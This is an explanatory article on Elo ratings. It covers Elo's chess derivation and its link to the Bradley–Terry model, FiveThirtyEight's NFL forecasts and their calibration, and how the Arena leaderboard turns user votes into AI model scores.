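# Elo ratings in chess, sports forecasting and AI model leaderboards

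## How Elo ratings work and how they relate to the Bradley–Terry model

An Elo rating is a number that represents a competitor's strength relative to others in the same pool, so only the differences between ratings have meaning. The difference between two competitors' ratings gives an expected score, which is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each game the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physics professor in Milwaukee and a chess master, designed the system for tournament chess. It is now also used in other games, in sports forecasting and by Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes.

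### What Elo set out to fix

In 1959 the president of the US Chess Federation named Elo chairman of a committee to review its ratings, which were then calculated by a method Kenneth Harkness had devised. For short tournaments, Harkness calculated a player's performance rating by taking the average rating of their opponents, adding 50 points for every win and subtracting 50 for every loss. The player's overall rating was the average of their last four performance ratings. A 2200 player who won all five games against opponents averaging 1800 got a performance rating of 2050, which lowered their overall rating despite the perfect score. A 1400 player who lost all five games to the same opponents got 1550, which raised theirs.

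Elo also argued that a formula nobody has derived from first principles is likely to contain hidden assumptions, and he wanted a system that followed from the theory of measurement and probability. The World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo* dates the US federation's adoption of his system to its 1960 meeting in Saint Louis. The world federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and Elo did the calculations himself until the mid-1980s. He described the full method in a 1978 book.

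### From a rating gap to an expected score

Elo assumed that one player's performances over many games follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around an average level. A performance here means all the judgments and decisions a player makes in a game, which nobody can measure directly. American players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide, and Elo set that width equal to one standard deviation of a single player's performances. About two thirds of a player's performances then fall within 200 points of the average.

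If two players are rated 200 points apart and each player's performance varies with a standard deviation of 200 points, the difference between their performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. The weaker player performs better only when that difference falls more than 200 points below its average, which is 0.71 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of this is 24%, so the stronger player has a 76% chance of performing better.

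Strictly, 0.76 is a share of the points, not a chance of winning. A player could earn that share over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws. For this reason, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, prefers the term "points expectation" to "win probability".

When Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world championship in 1972, FIDE's July list rated him 125 points higher. The table converts that gap into an expected score of 67%, or 13.4 points from the 20 games they actually played. Fischer scored 12.5. The shortfall of 0.9 was within the standard deviation for such a score, which Elo put at about two points.

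Elo also worked out a version with a slightly different bell curve, one with thicker tails. It leads to the logistic formula:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

According to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), this is the version that nearly everyone now uses. The two curves give almost the same expected scores, and the differences show up more clearly as odds:

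| Rating gap | Expected score, normal | Expected score, logistic | Odds, normal | Odds, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 12 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 58 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The normal curve and the formula in powers of 10 agree closely at a difference of 200 points, partly by luck. At that difference, which is one class interval, the normal curve gives odds of 3.17 to 1. The other formula divides the difference by 400, so it gives odds of 10^(200/400), the square root of 10, or about 3.162 to 1.

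It is hard to tell from game results whether the normal or the logistic curve fits chess better. Elo calculated that in a 100-game match between players 400 points apart, the two predictions would differ by 1.2 points, while chance alone would move the score by 2.7. Even 1,000 games would separate them only modestly. He slightly preferred the logistic curve because long series of measurements tend to contain more large deviations than the normal curve predicts. The choice matters mainly when the players' ratings are far apart. At a 600-point gap, the logistic curve gives the weaker player nearly twice the expected score that the normal curve does.

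### The update after a game

Elo's second formula changes the ratings once a result is in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K, or K-factor, sets how far one result moves a rating. Suppose K is 32 and a 1600 player beats an 1800 player. The winner's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24, and the actual score was 1. The winner's rating therefore rises by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1624, and the loser's drops to 1776. A draw would have moved about 8 points to the weaker player, and a win for the stronger player would have moved about 8 points the other way. If the ratings are accurate and no games are drawn, these exchanges cancel out over time, since the weaker player gains 24 points in about 24% of games and loses 8 in the other 76%.

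In Elo's day, K ranged from 10 to 32. FIDE used 10 because its events were long and its masters' strength was fairly stable. The US federation used 32 because most of its tournaments were short weekend events and its players varied widely. Robbins reports in *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model* that FIDE now starts newcomers at a K of 40, reduces it to 20 after 30 games and fixes it at 10 once a player reaches a rating of 2400.

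Robbins also simulated how the choice of K affects accuracy. He gave each imaginary player a fixed true skill, started all of them at a rating of 1500 and ran 250 rounds of random pairings. With K at 40, the ratings approached the true skills quickly but then kept fluctuating around them, with a correlation just below 0.95. With K at 10, they moved slowly but reached a correlation above 0.98. Win probabilities were harder to estimate than rankings. For K of 20 or more, Robbins's measure of their error stayed above 10% on average. The simulation favors a small K because its players' skills never change. Real players improve and decline, and their ratings adjust to those changes more slowly when K is small.

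### The Bradley–Terry model

Mathematicians had already found the underlying model twice by the time Elo worked out his logistic version. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published it in a 1929 paper on chess tournaments, whose English title is *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. Zermelo looked for the playing strengths that would make a tournament's actual results most probable. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls the paper "far ahead of its time" and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model, which was named after them.

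In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor has a fixed positive strength, and the chance that one beats another equals its share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A competitor of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times in four. To get from here to Elo, set each strength to 10^(R/400), where R is the rating. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength:

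P(A beats B) = 10^(A/400) / (10^(A/400) + 10^(B/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B on the right are the two ratings, and the last expression is the logistic Elo formula. The players from the earlier example have strengths of 10^4, or 10,000, and 10^4.5, or about 31,623. The weaker player's share of the total is 10,000 out of 41,623, which is the same 0.24. Elo ratings therefore measure Bradley–Terry strength on a logarithmic scale, where adding 400 points multiplies strength by ten.

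The logarithm turns multiplication of odds into addition of rating points. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, the model makes A a 9-to-1 favourite over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the condition that odds multiply in this way to the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that requiring it leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. This strong assumption lets a rating list predict games between players who have never met, but the model fails where the assumption doesn't hold.

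### The update as a gradient step

The link extends to the update rule. Statisticians fit a model like this one by maximum likelihood: they look for the ratings under which the observed results were most probable. For a single game, let s be 1 if the player won and 0 if the player lost, and let E be the expected score. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is

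L = s × ln E + (1 − s) × ln(1 − E)

To raise L, one needs its slope with respect to the player's own rating, r. From the logistic formula,

dE/dr = (ln 10 / 400) × E × (1 − E)

Differentiating L and substituting this slope, the factors E and 1 − E cancel in turn:

dL/dr = (ln 10 / 400) × (s × (1 − E) − (1 − s) × E) = (ln 10 / 400) × (s − E)

The slope with respect to the opponent's rating is the same with the sign reversed, so a small step uphill raises one rating by a constant times (actual score − expected score) and lowers the other by the same amount. This is Elo's update, where K combines the step size and the factor ln 10/400. A draw counts as half a win and half a loss, so s is 0.5. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) describe Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, a method that improves a fit by making one small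 correction per observation.

The cancellation depends on the logistic curve. With the normal curve, the slope has an extra factor that changes with the rating gap, so Elo's original update was not an exact gradient step, as *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* points out.

### Running updates and full fits

Elo updates ratings one game at a time. A statistician with the complete record can instead find the strengths that maximize the sum of the log-likelihoods of all the games. At that maximum, the slopes with respect to each player's strength sum to zero, so each player's total expected score equals their total actual score. Elo's update, K × (actual − expected), calculated at these strengths and summed over the whole record, is therefore zero for every player.

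Unlike a full Bradley–Terry fit, Elo ratings depend on the order of games. Suppose players A and B both start at 1500, with K at 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A's rating rises to 1516 and B's falls to 1484. A is then a slight favourite, so A loses 17.5 points in the second game and ends at 1498.5. If A loses first, A ends at 1501.5. A full fit rates the players equal in both cases. The effect is small here, but over a long record it makes recent results count for more than old ones.

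Elo's running update suits competitors whose strength changes. A chess player's rating should reflect current form, and the update gradually reduces the influence of old games, so nobody has to decide when to discard them. A full Bradley–Terry fit assumes that strengths have stayed the same, so it gives a game from ten years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. When that assumption holds, the full fit is the natural choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it over Elo updates whenever the whole history is available, and Arena's scores come from a fit of this kind.

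Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved that ratings from Elo's running update, when averaged over enough games, come close to the true strengths. Under a wide range of conditions, they do so at a rate that matches the best methods that fit all the games at once. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that strengths are fixed and that ratings cannot exceed a cap. The result applies to the averaged ratings and not to the rating at any one moment, which keeps changing when K is fixed.

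Elo used both approaches. To produce FIDE's first international list, he gave every player the same starting number, computed ratings from the existing tournament records, used those as the opponents' ratings in the next calculation, and repeated the cycle until the numbers stopped changing. He illustrated the method with 342 games that nine masters played between 1846 and 1862. After four cycles, Paul Morphy was rated about 140 points above Adolf Anderssen. Elo warned against reading much into the figures, because sixteen years was too long a span and some of the careers overlapped only at their ends, so one number per player could not describe what had happened.

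### What the model requires

The first requirement is that a single number can describe each competitor. Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ratings that reproduced these results would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of games in each pairing, a Bradley–Terry fit rates all three the same and predicts 50% everywhere, an error of 20 percentage points in every pairing. More data would make the estimates more precise without reducing this error.

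Full cycles are the extreme case of a general limit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate head-to-head probabilities, which the model describes with n − 1 numbers. For 100 competitors, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 numbers. The model therefore cannot represent an advantage that depends on the particular opponent, such as a style that troubles only one rival.

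The results must also be representative of the games the rating is supposed to predict. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes pairings are independent of the competitors' strengths, but that the two may be linked in real data. Selective reporting is a more obvious problem, because a player who could submit only their good tournaments would be rated too high, and no one could detect this from the submitted games. FIDE's rules in Elo's time partly prevented this by requiring a full table of every game in an event.

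Finally, the comparisons must connect the whole field, with wins in both directions. The mathematician L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, and Hamilton and colleagues quote it: however the competitors are split into two groups, someone in the second group must have beaten someone in the first at least once. If two groups have never met, adding 300 points to everyone in one of them changes no prediction about any recorded game, so the data cannot determine the gap between the groups. If they have met and one group won every game, as happens with even a single undefeated player, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, and the estimates grow without limit.

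A running update produces finite ratings in all these situations, which can mislead. When two groups never play each other, the gap between their ratings reflects only their starting ratings.

### The arbitrary zero and rating drift

Only rating differences enter the formulas, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every expected score unchanged. Elo observed that a chess rating scale has no fixed points like the ice point and steam point of a temperature scale. He kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it. Without fixed points, ratings from separate pools are not comparable. According to the University at Buffalo notes, Chess.com ratings are more than 200 points higher than FIDE ratings overall.

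A pool's ratings can also drift over time. When both players have the same K, a game moves points from one to the other, so the total changes only when players enter or leave. A player who enters at 1200, improves, and retires at 1700 has taken 500 points from opponents, and those points leave the pool. Unless they are replaced, the ratings of players whose skill has not changed will fall. Elo called this deflation, and he considered controlling it essential to any rating system. Inflation occurs when points enter the pool faster than skill does.

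Improving juniors were the main source of the problem. Elo calculated that underrating a player by 50 points can shift the expected score by as much as 7 percentage points. At a K of 32, a shift that large makes each opponent lose about 2 points more per game than they should. In US Open tournaments of the 1970s, he found that juniors rated below 1700 gained 31 points on average, while adults rated above 1700 lost 11.

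Elo's remedies all added points to the pool where skill was growing. Administrators could rate the newcomers in a tournament first and use their new ratings when calculating everyone else's, so that established players did not lose points because a beginner's rating was wrong. They could give new players a higher K, award bonus points for performances too good to be chance, and return points to the opponents of fast improvers. Elo also advised tracking the average rating of established players aged 25 to 40 each year, since a steady trend in that group would suggest drift.

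Deflation has remained a problem since Elo's death. FIDE rates only games played in person, and during the pandemic many young players kept improving online while their ratings stayed the same. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 by 40% of the gap between it and 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1900 became 1940. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* describes the 2024 changes as a response to rating inflation, but adding points to ratings that have fallen too low corrects deflation in Elo's sense.

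Checking such a correction requires a measure of skill from outside the rating system, which chess has because computer programs now play far better than any human. The University at Buffalo notes compare ratings with the share of a player's moves that match a strong program's first choice. The relationship was curved before the correction, but very close to a straight line in games from the second half of 2024. With a second measure, based on how much value players lose per move, the relationship still curved at ratings below 1800.

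## How FiveThirtyEight turned Elo ratings into win probabilities

Elo's formulas need only a list of results, so they can be applied to almost any contest between two sides. In 2014 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, adapted them to the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football. He added adjustments for home advantage, margin of victory and changes to teams' players between seasons, all of which Elo's chess formulas ignored. Paine's *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!* (2015) reproduces Silver's explanation of the model and describes the changes FiveThirtyEight made a year later.

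### Ratings, point spreads and seasons

Silver kept the logistic formula and set the average team at 1500. Most NFL teams rate between 1300 and 1700, though the Detroit Lions fell to 1223 in 2009. He set K at 20. Baseball needs a smaller K because its teams play many more games and each game carries less information.

Playing at home has historically been worth about 65 rating points, which the model adds to the home team's rating before calculating its chances. Suppose a team rated 1600 hosts one rated 1500. The effective gap is 165 points, and the home team's win probability is

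1 / (1 + 10^(−165/400)) = 0.72

Dividing the same gap by 25 gives the point spread, the number of points by which the favourite is expected to win. Here the spread is 6.6 points, including 2.6 for home advantage.

Between seasons the model moves every rating one third of the way back to the average, so a team that finished at 1800 starts the next year at 1700. Early-season ratings therefore mostly reflect last year's teams, and the forecasts based on them are less confident. FiveThirtyEight used the same kind of reversion for basketball. Harvard Sports Analysis Collective's *A Simple Improvement to FiveThirtyEight's NBA Elo Model* (2019) argues that this reversion did too little to account for off-season changes. The article proposes starting the season with a larger K and shrinking it as teams play more games.

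In 2015, FiveThirtyEight changed how it rated new teams. It had started every franchise at 1500, but new NFL teams have played at a level of about 1300 since the league's 1970 merger with a rival. A team that enters at 1500 and plays like a 1300 team loses about 200 points to its opponents, which is the kind of inflation Elo worried about in chess. FiveThirtyEight lowered the starting rating for new teams to 1300 and raised the target of the yearly reversion to 1505 to balance their low ratings.

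The basketball version gave the home team 100 points instead of 65. In *FiveThirtyEight's Elo Ratings and Logistic Regression*, nicidob objects that this implies a 64% chance of a home win between equal teams, when home teams win about 60% of the time. About 70 points would fit better.

### Rewarding big wins without inflating favourites

Chess games have no margin of victory. An Elo system for international soccer gave Silver the idea of counting the margin, and he multiplied K by the natural logarithm ln(margin + 1). The logarithm makes each extra point count for less, so a 14-point win has a multiplier of 2.7 and a 28-point win has one of only 3.4.

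In ordinary Elo, an accurately rated favourite gains a little from each win and loses more from each defeat, and these changes balance out on average. But favourites tend to win by more points than they lose by, so if rating changes grow with the margin, favourites gain too much from their wins and their ratings creep upward. Silver called this autocorrelation, because a team's current rating then helps to predict which way its rating will move next.

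His correction shrinks the multiplier when the higher-rated team wins and enlarges it when the lower-rated team wins:

multiplier = ln(|points| + 1) × 2.2 / ((winner's rating − loser's rating) × 0.001 + 2.2)

Here "points" is the difference in the final score. The rating change is K × multiplier × (actual score − expected score). Home advantage affects the expected score but is not part of the multiplier.

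In the example above, suppose the 1600 team wins at home by 14. The logarithm is ln 15, or 2.71, and the correction is 2.2/2.3, or 0.96, so the multiplier is 2.59. The home team's expected score was 0.72, so it gains 20 × 2.59 × 0.28, or about 14 points, and the visitor loses the same number. If the visitor wins by 14 instead, the rating difference in the formula is −100, the correction becomes 2.2/2.1, and about 41 points change hands. The same calculation for other margins gives:

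| Winning margin | Rating points moved if the home team wins | Rating points moved if the visitor wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 14 | 14 | 41 |
| 28 | 18 | 51 |

Suppose this home team typically wins by 13 and loses by 10. Without the correction, it would gain 14.7 rating points for a win and lose 34.6 for a defeat. With a 72% chance of winning, it would gain about 1 rating point per game on average, even though its rating was already accurate. With the correction, the average gain is close to zero. The result depends on the margins chosen, so the formula reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

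The constants 2.2 and 0.001 don't follow from the Bradley–Terry model. In research notes on the formula, Morse treats ordinary Elo updates as gradient steps for a logistic regression and finds that the autocorrelation term doesn't quite fit that interpretation.

### From single games to a championship

A team's chance of winning the title depends on its whole remaining schedule, other teams' results and the league's tiebreaking rules. No simple formula accounts for all of these, so FiveThirtyEight simulated the rest of the season. For each remaining game, a program calculated the win probability and drew a random number to pick the winner. It then applied the tiebreakers, filled the playoff places and simulated the playoffs in the same way. FiveThirtyEight repeated this thousands of times and updated the projections every week. If a team won the championship in 1,500 of 10,000 simulated seasons,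 its estimated chance of winning the title would be 15%.

Even the best teams have low odds of winning the title. A team with a 72% chance of winning each of four playoff games wins all four only 27% of the time, and it first has to reach the playoffs. Before the 2015 season, the model's two top-rated teams, the Seattle Seahawks and New England Patriots, had title odds of 15% and 14%.

### Checking the probabilities

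One upset can't show that a 72% forecast was wrong, so forecasts are usually checked for calibration, meaning that teams given a 72% chance should win about 72% of the time. FiveThirtyEight began publishing such checks of its own forecasts in 2019. In the 2020 NFL season, teams it gave a 55% chance won 63% of their games, while teams it gave a 60% chance won only 45%. Each group held few games, however, and all the differences between forecasts and results were within the 95% confidence intervals.

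Calibration alone is a weak standard, because someone who gave every home team the long-run home winning rate, about 55% in the NFL, would be roughly calibrated without knowing anything about the teams. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely winners from likely losers. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A 72% forecast scores 0.08 if the team wins and 0.52 if it loses, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

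FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2020 NFL regular season had a Brier score of 0.208, its best since 2015, and its favourites won 68.6% of their games. Giving both teams a 50% chance in every game would score 0.25, and chance in the games themselves limits how far below that a forecaster can get. If every favourite had a true 72% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster would average 0.20. For the same reason, Brier scores from different sports don't show which model is better. FiveThirtyEight's baseball forecasts scored 0.243 in 2020, largely because baseball games are more evenly matched. At a neutral site, its model gave the best team in baseball only a 72% chance against the worst.

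In *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?*, Robbins independently compared three NFL forecasting models using data from 2014 to 2022: FiveThirtyEight's basic Elo model, its later version that adjusts for quarterbacks, and ESPN's Football Power Index. All three picked winners more than 60% of the time, and their yearly Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.207 to 0.235. The basic Elo model had the best score, 0.207, in 2014, but scored 0.235 in 2022.

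Robbins also sorted each model's forecasts into 20 equal groups by win probability. Teams won more often than forecast in eight of the basic model's ten underdog groups, and in seven of the ten for each of the other two models. All three models were reasonably well calibrated but somewhat overestimated favourites' chances of winning.

### Why a calibrated forecast can lose money

Betting odds are a harder test than coin flips. The odds imply a win probability for each team, but the two add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the source of the bookmaker's profit. In one of Robbins's examples, the odds imply 54.5% for the favourite and 47.6% for the underdog, a total of 102.1%. Scaling both down so that they total 100% gives a forecast. None of the three models picked the winner as often as these forecasts did over the whole period, although the basic Elo model did better than them in the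 first two seasons.

Robbins then simulated betting $100 whenever a model gave a team a better chance than the odds implied. Bets based on the basic Elo model covered about 85% of games and lost 3.7% of the money staked. Bets based on ESPN's index lost 2.5%, and those based on the quarterback version lost 6.7%. The quarterback version covers only 2019 to 2022, while the basic model's figure also includes its profitable first two seasons. The quarterback version did better against the odds than the basic model in three of those four years, so its larger overall loss doesn't show that adjusting for quarterbacks made the forecasts worse.

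Silver had given a similar warning when he launched the model. When he tested the formula on past seasons, it picked the right side of the bookmakers' point spread 51% of the time, but a bettor needs about 52.4% to break even at the usual odds.

Even without the bookmaker's cut, betting with a perfectly calibrated model can fail to make money, because the model may lack information that bookmakers have. Suppose it gives the favourites in 200 games a 60% chance each, and 120 of them win. Suppose also that the bookmakers know about injuries, and correctly give 100 of those favourites a 50% chance and the other 100 a 70% chance. Someone following the model would bet on the first group, which looks underpriced, and against the second, which looks overpriced. Both sets of bets would win as often as the bookmakers expected, so the bettor would break even before the cut and lose money after it.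 The missing information makes the model's Brier score worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.23 for the bookmakers.

The opening game of 2014 produced such a disagreement. Silver's model made Seattle a 10-point favourite over the Green Bay Packers, while the bookmakers favoured Seattle by six. Green Bay's star quarterback, Aaron Rodgers, had been injured the previous season and was now back. The model used only final scores, dates and venues, so it could not account for his return.

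Robbins suggests that the models did best against the betting market in their early years because bettors had not yet begun to use the published forecasts and move the odds. He calls this highly speculative, and the yearly returns are too erratic to show whether he is right. Bets based on ESPN's index, for example, made 17.7% in 2014 and lost 24.5% in 2020.

Silver described the model as a benchmark that accounts for wins and losses, margins and strength of schedule, and never presented it as a way to beat the bookmakers. Anyone can reproduce it from public scores and see exactly why a rating changed, whereas ESPN keeps the details of its index private. It is also easy to build. Silver has since written in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin, that people could probably get an AI model to write a basic Elo-type system for them, though not his more advanced models. Comparing other models with a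 simple baseline also shows how much extra information improves the forecasts. In Robbins's data, the quarterback version had a better Brier score than basic Elo in all four seasons when both were running.

### From Elo to ELWAY

FiveThirtyEight introduced the quarterback version in 2019. By 2022, its NFL forecasts also adjusted for the visiting team's travel, at 4 rating points per 1,000 miles, and gave 25 points to a team coming off a week without a game. These adjustments changed the forecast for each game, but teams still exchanged rating points afterward.

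The site stopped covering sports in 2023, when Silver left, according to Front Office Sports. ABC News, its owner by then, closed it on March 5, 2025, as Owen reported in *FiveThirtyEight is shutting down as part of broader cuts at ABC* (2025). Neil Paine, who had written about the ratings for FiveThirtyEight, was still publishing NFL Elo ratings in January 2026 in *2025 NFL Power Ratings and Projections*.

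Silver moved further from the original design with ELWAY, an NFL model new in 2025 that "shares only some elements with Elo rating systems", according to Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work*. ELWAY still updates each team's rating after its games and adjusts for the opponent's strength. But it rates offense and defense separately and relies heavily on statistics such as yards per play, which predict future games better than the score alone. The two teams' ratings no longer have to move by equal and opposite amounts, so a high-scoring game without mistakes can raise both teams' ratings. At the start of a season, ELWAY gives equal weight to last year's ratings and an assessment of the current players, instead of pulling every team toward the same average.

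ELWAY also makes a small adjustment for the results of earlier games between the two teams that season, an opponent-specific effect that a single Elo rating can't represent. Silver, George and McKown-Dawson (2026), in *ELWAY NFL projections*, simulated the rest of the season 10,000 times. Within each simulation, a team's results change its later forecasts, and a losing team becomes more likely to bench its quarterback. They judged that the model had a "pretty good postseason" after overestimating the Kansas City Chiefs and the Detroit Lions in the regular season. ELWAY's page still lists an Elo rating for each team so that readers can compare it with FiveThirtyEight's old figures, but Silver Bulletin now calculates it from the team's offensive and defensive ratings.

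## How Arena turns users' votes into AI model scores, and what the scores measure

Arena, the AI comparison platform, has the person who asked a question vote on which of two answers is better, since there is no equivalent of a football game's final score to settle it. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to millions of these votes and publishes each AI model's strength as a score on the Elo scale.

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a University of California, Berkeley project launched by the research group LMSYS. It became a company in 2025, began selling evaluations that September and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and sales running at $100 million a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that revenue to the paid evaluations, whose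 customers include AI labs. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Preqin's *Arena* records that investors put in a further $200 million in October 2026.

### From a prompt to a score

A user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user votes for one answer or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

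Arena excludes some votes from the leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that limits how many battles count for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Without it, a few stock greetings and riddles could have a large effect on the scores. Arena also uses an AI classifier to find conversations in which the user tries to learn which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. It discards these votes, which make up less than 4% of the total, because the comparison is no longer blind. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

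LMSYS at first used the votes to make running Elo updates, as a chess federation would, but the resulting ratings depended heavily on the order of the battles. According to Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, LMSYS moved to a Bradley–Terry fit because of this noise. The full fit assumes fixed strengths, which also suits AI models because a released version mostly stays the same, with some exceptions. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes cast since the start of that month.

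*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the scores as coefficients from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle becomes one row of a table with a column for every model. The row has +1 in the left model's column, −1 in the right model's column and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds one coefficient per model, and subtracting one model's coefficient from another's gives the log-odds that the second model beats the first. Multiplying the coefficients by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale, and adding a constant brings them into a familiar range.

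That shared scale is one reason people still call the scores "Elo". Arena's *FAQ* calls the method Bradley–Terry and describes it only as similar to Elo, but news coverage seldom makes the distinction. For example, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, labels the numbers "ELO" throughout.

A tie counts as half a win for each side, as it does in chess. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of Arena battles, the three possible outcomes are recorded as 0, 0.5 and 1. Ties are common, and the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes in the version of the list that Arena publishes without them. Leaving out ties also spreads the scores slightly further apart. In mid-November 2026, the gap between first and tenth place was 29 points with ties and 36 without.

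### Corrections for style and position

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it has headings and bullet points. Arena's remedy is style control, which adds terms for such features to the regression:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style coefficient × difference in style

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one usually writes more, and voters choose its answers 55% of the time for that reason alone. An ordinary fit would put the wordier model 35 points ahead. With a term for length, the fit can assign those 35 points to length and rate the models equal. It can separate the two effects because the wordier model still gives the shorter answer in some battles, and the fit compares its results in those battles with its results in the rest.

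Style control moves some models many places in the rankings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview rose from 125th in a late October 2026 list without style control to 91st in a mid-November list with it, on the same 14,547 votes. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from 11th to 31st, with almost no change in its votes. The lists are about three weeks apart, but newly added models account for only a few of the places MiMo lost.

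Style control can also remove credit that an answer deserves. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and a regression on votes can't fully distinguish useful detail from padding. Arena considers it reasonable to reward style because clear communication is part of a good answer, and sees polish that hides mistakes as the main danger. In August 2025 Arena went back to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

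In May 2026 Arena added two more terms of this kind to its regression. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the user's next message. Votes in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. The new terms adjust for both biases, so a model no longer gains from being randomly placed on the left or in a conversation started by a model from the same organization. The new battles also shifted the mix of prompts toward longer and harder requests and more coding.

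### Weights, intervals and rank spreads

Some models appear in more battles than others. New ones have had little time to collect votes, and withdrawn ones can't collect any more. Since July 2025 Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears, so that the most common pairings don't dominate the fit. The weighting matters when a model does better against some opponents than its score implies. It would make little difference if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, because every pairing would then imply the same strengths. Uneven weights also make the scores less precise, and Arena's confidence intervals widened when it introduced the weighting.

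Arena changed how it calculates those intervals at the same time. It had used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the recorded battles, refits the model to each and measures how much the scores vary. It switched to a formula from large-sample statistical theory, which gave nearly identical intervals in a fraction of the computing time. Both methods measure only sampling error. The ± 5 in a score of 1507 ± 5 accounts for chance variation in which battles took place, but not for voters or prompts that are unrepresentative of the uses a reader has in mind.

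Since November 2025 each model has also had a rank spread, the range of places that the intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

In the mid-November list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 ± 10, a range of 1516 to 1536. No other model's range lay entirely above this one, so its best possible rank was 1. Two models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (1527) and Meta's Muse Wonder (1517), had upper limits above 1516, so Carbon's worst possible rank was 3. The range of possible ranks is much wider farther down the list, where scores are closer together. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 1485 ± 10 from about 4,000 votes, was listed 24th but could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

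Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, so it can count models as tied even when the votes separate them. Claude Opus 5.5, at 1507 ± 6, had a rank spread of 3 to 10 and counted as tied with Gemini 4 Carbon because either could have been third. But the votes did separate the two models, since the upper limit of Opus 5.5's score was 1513 and the lower limit of Carbon's was 1516.

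### Reading a gap as a win rate

On Arena, an expected score is the share of battles a model should win, with ties counting half. In the list for the week ending September 6, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead gives an expected score of 50.3%. The top ten were within about 15 points of each other, so the leader had an expected score of only 52% against the model in tenth place.

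By November 22, the top scores had spread out a little. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published that day used 9.2 million votes to rank 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the tenth-placed model had 1501. The 26-point gap between first and tenth gives the leader an expected score of 54%, so someone who used both models would prefer the tenth-placed one's answer nearly half the time.

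Older models put these gaps in proportion. The mid-November list gives:

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (1526) | Opponent's score | Gap | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, in second place | 1522 | 4 | 51% |
| OpenAI's highest-ranked model, in 23rd place | 1485 | 41 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025 | 1445 | 81 | 61% |
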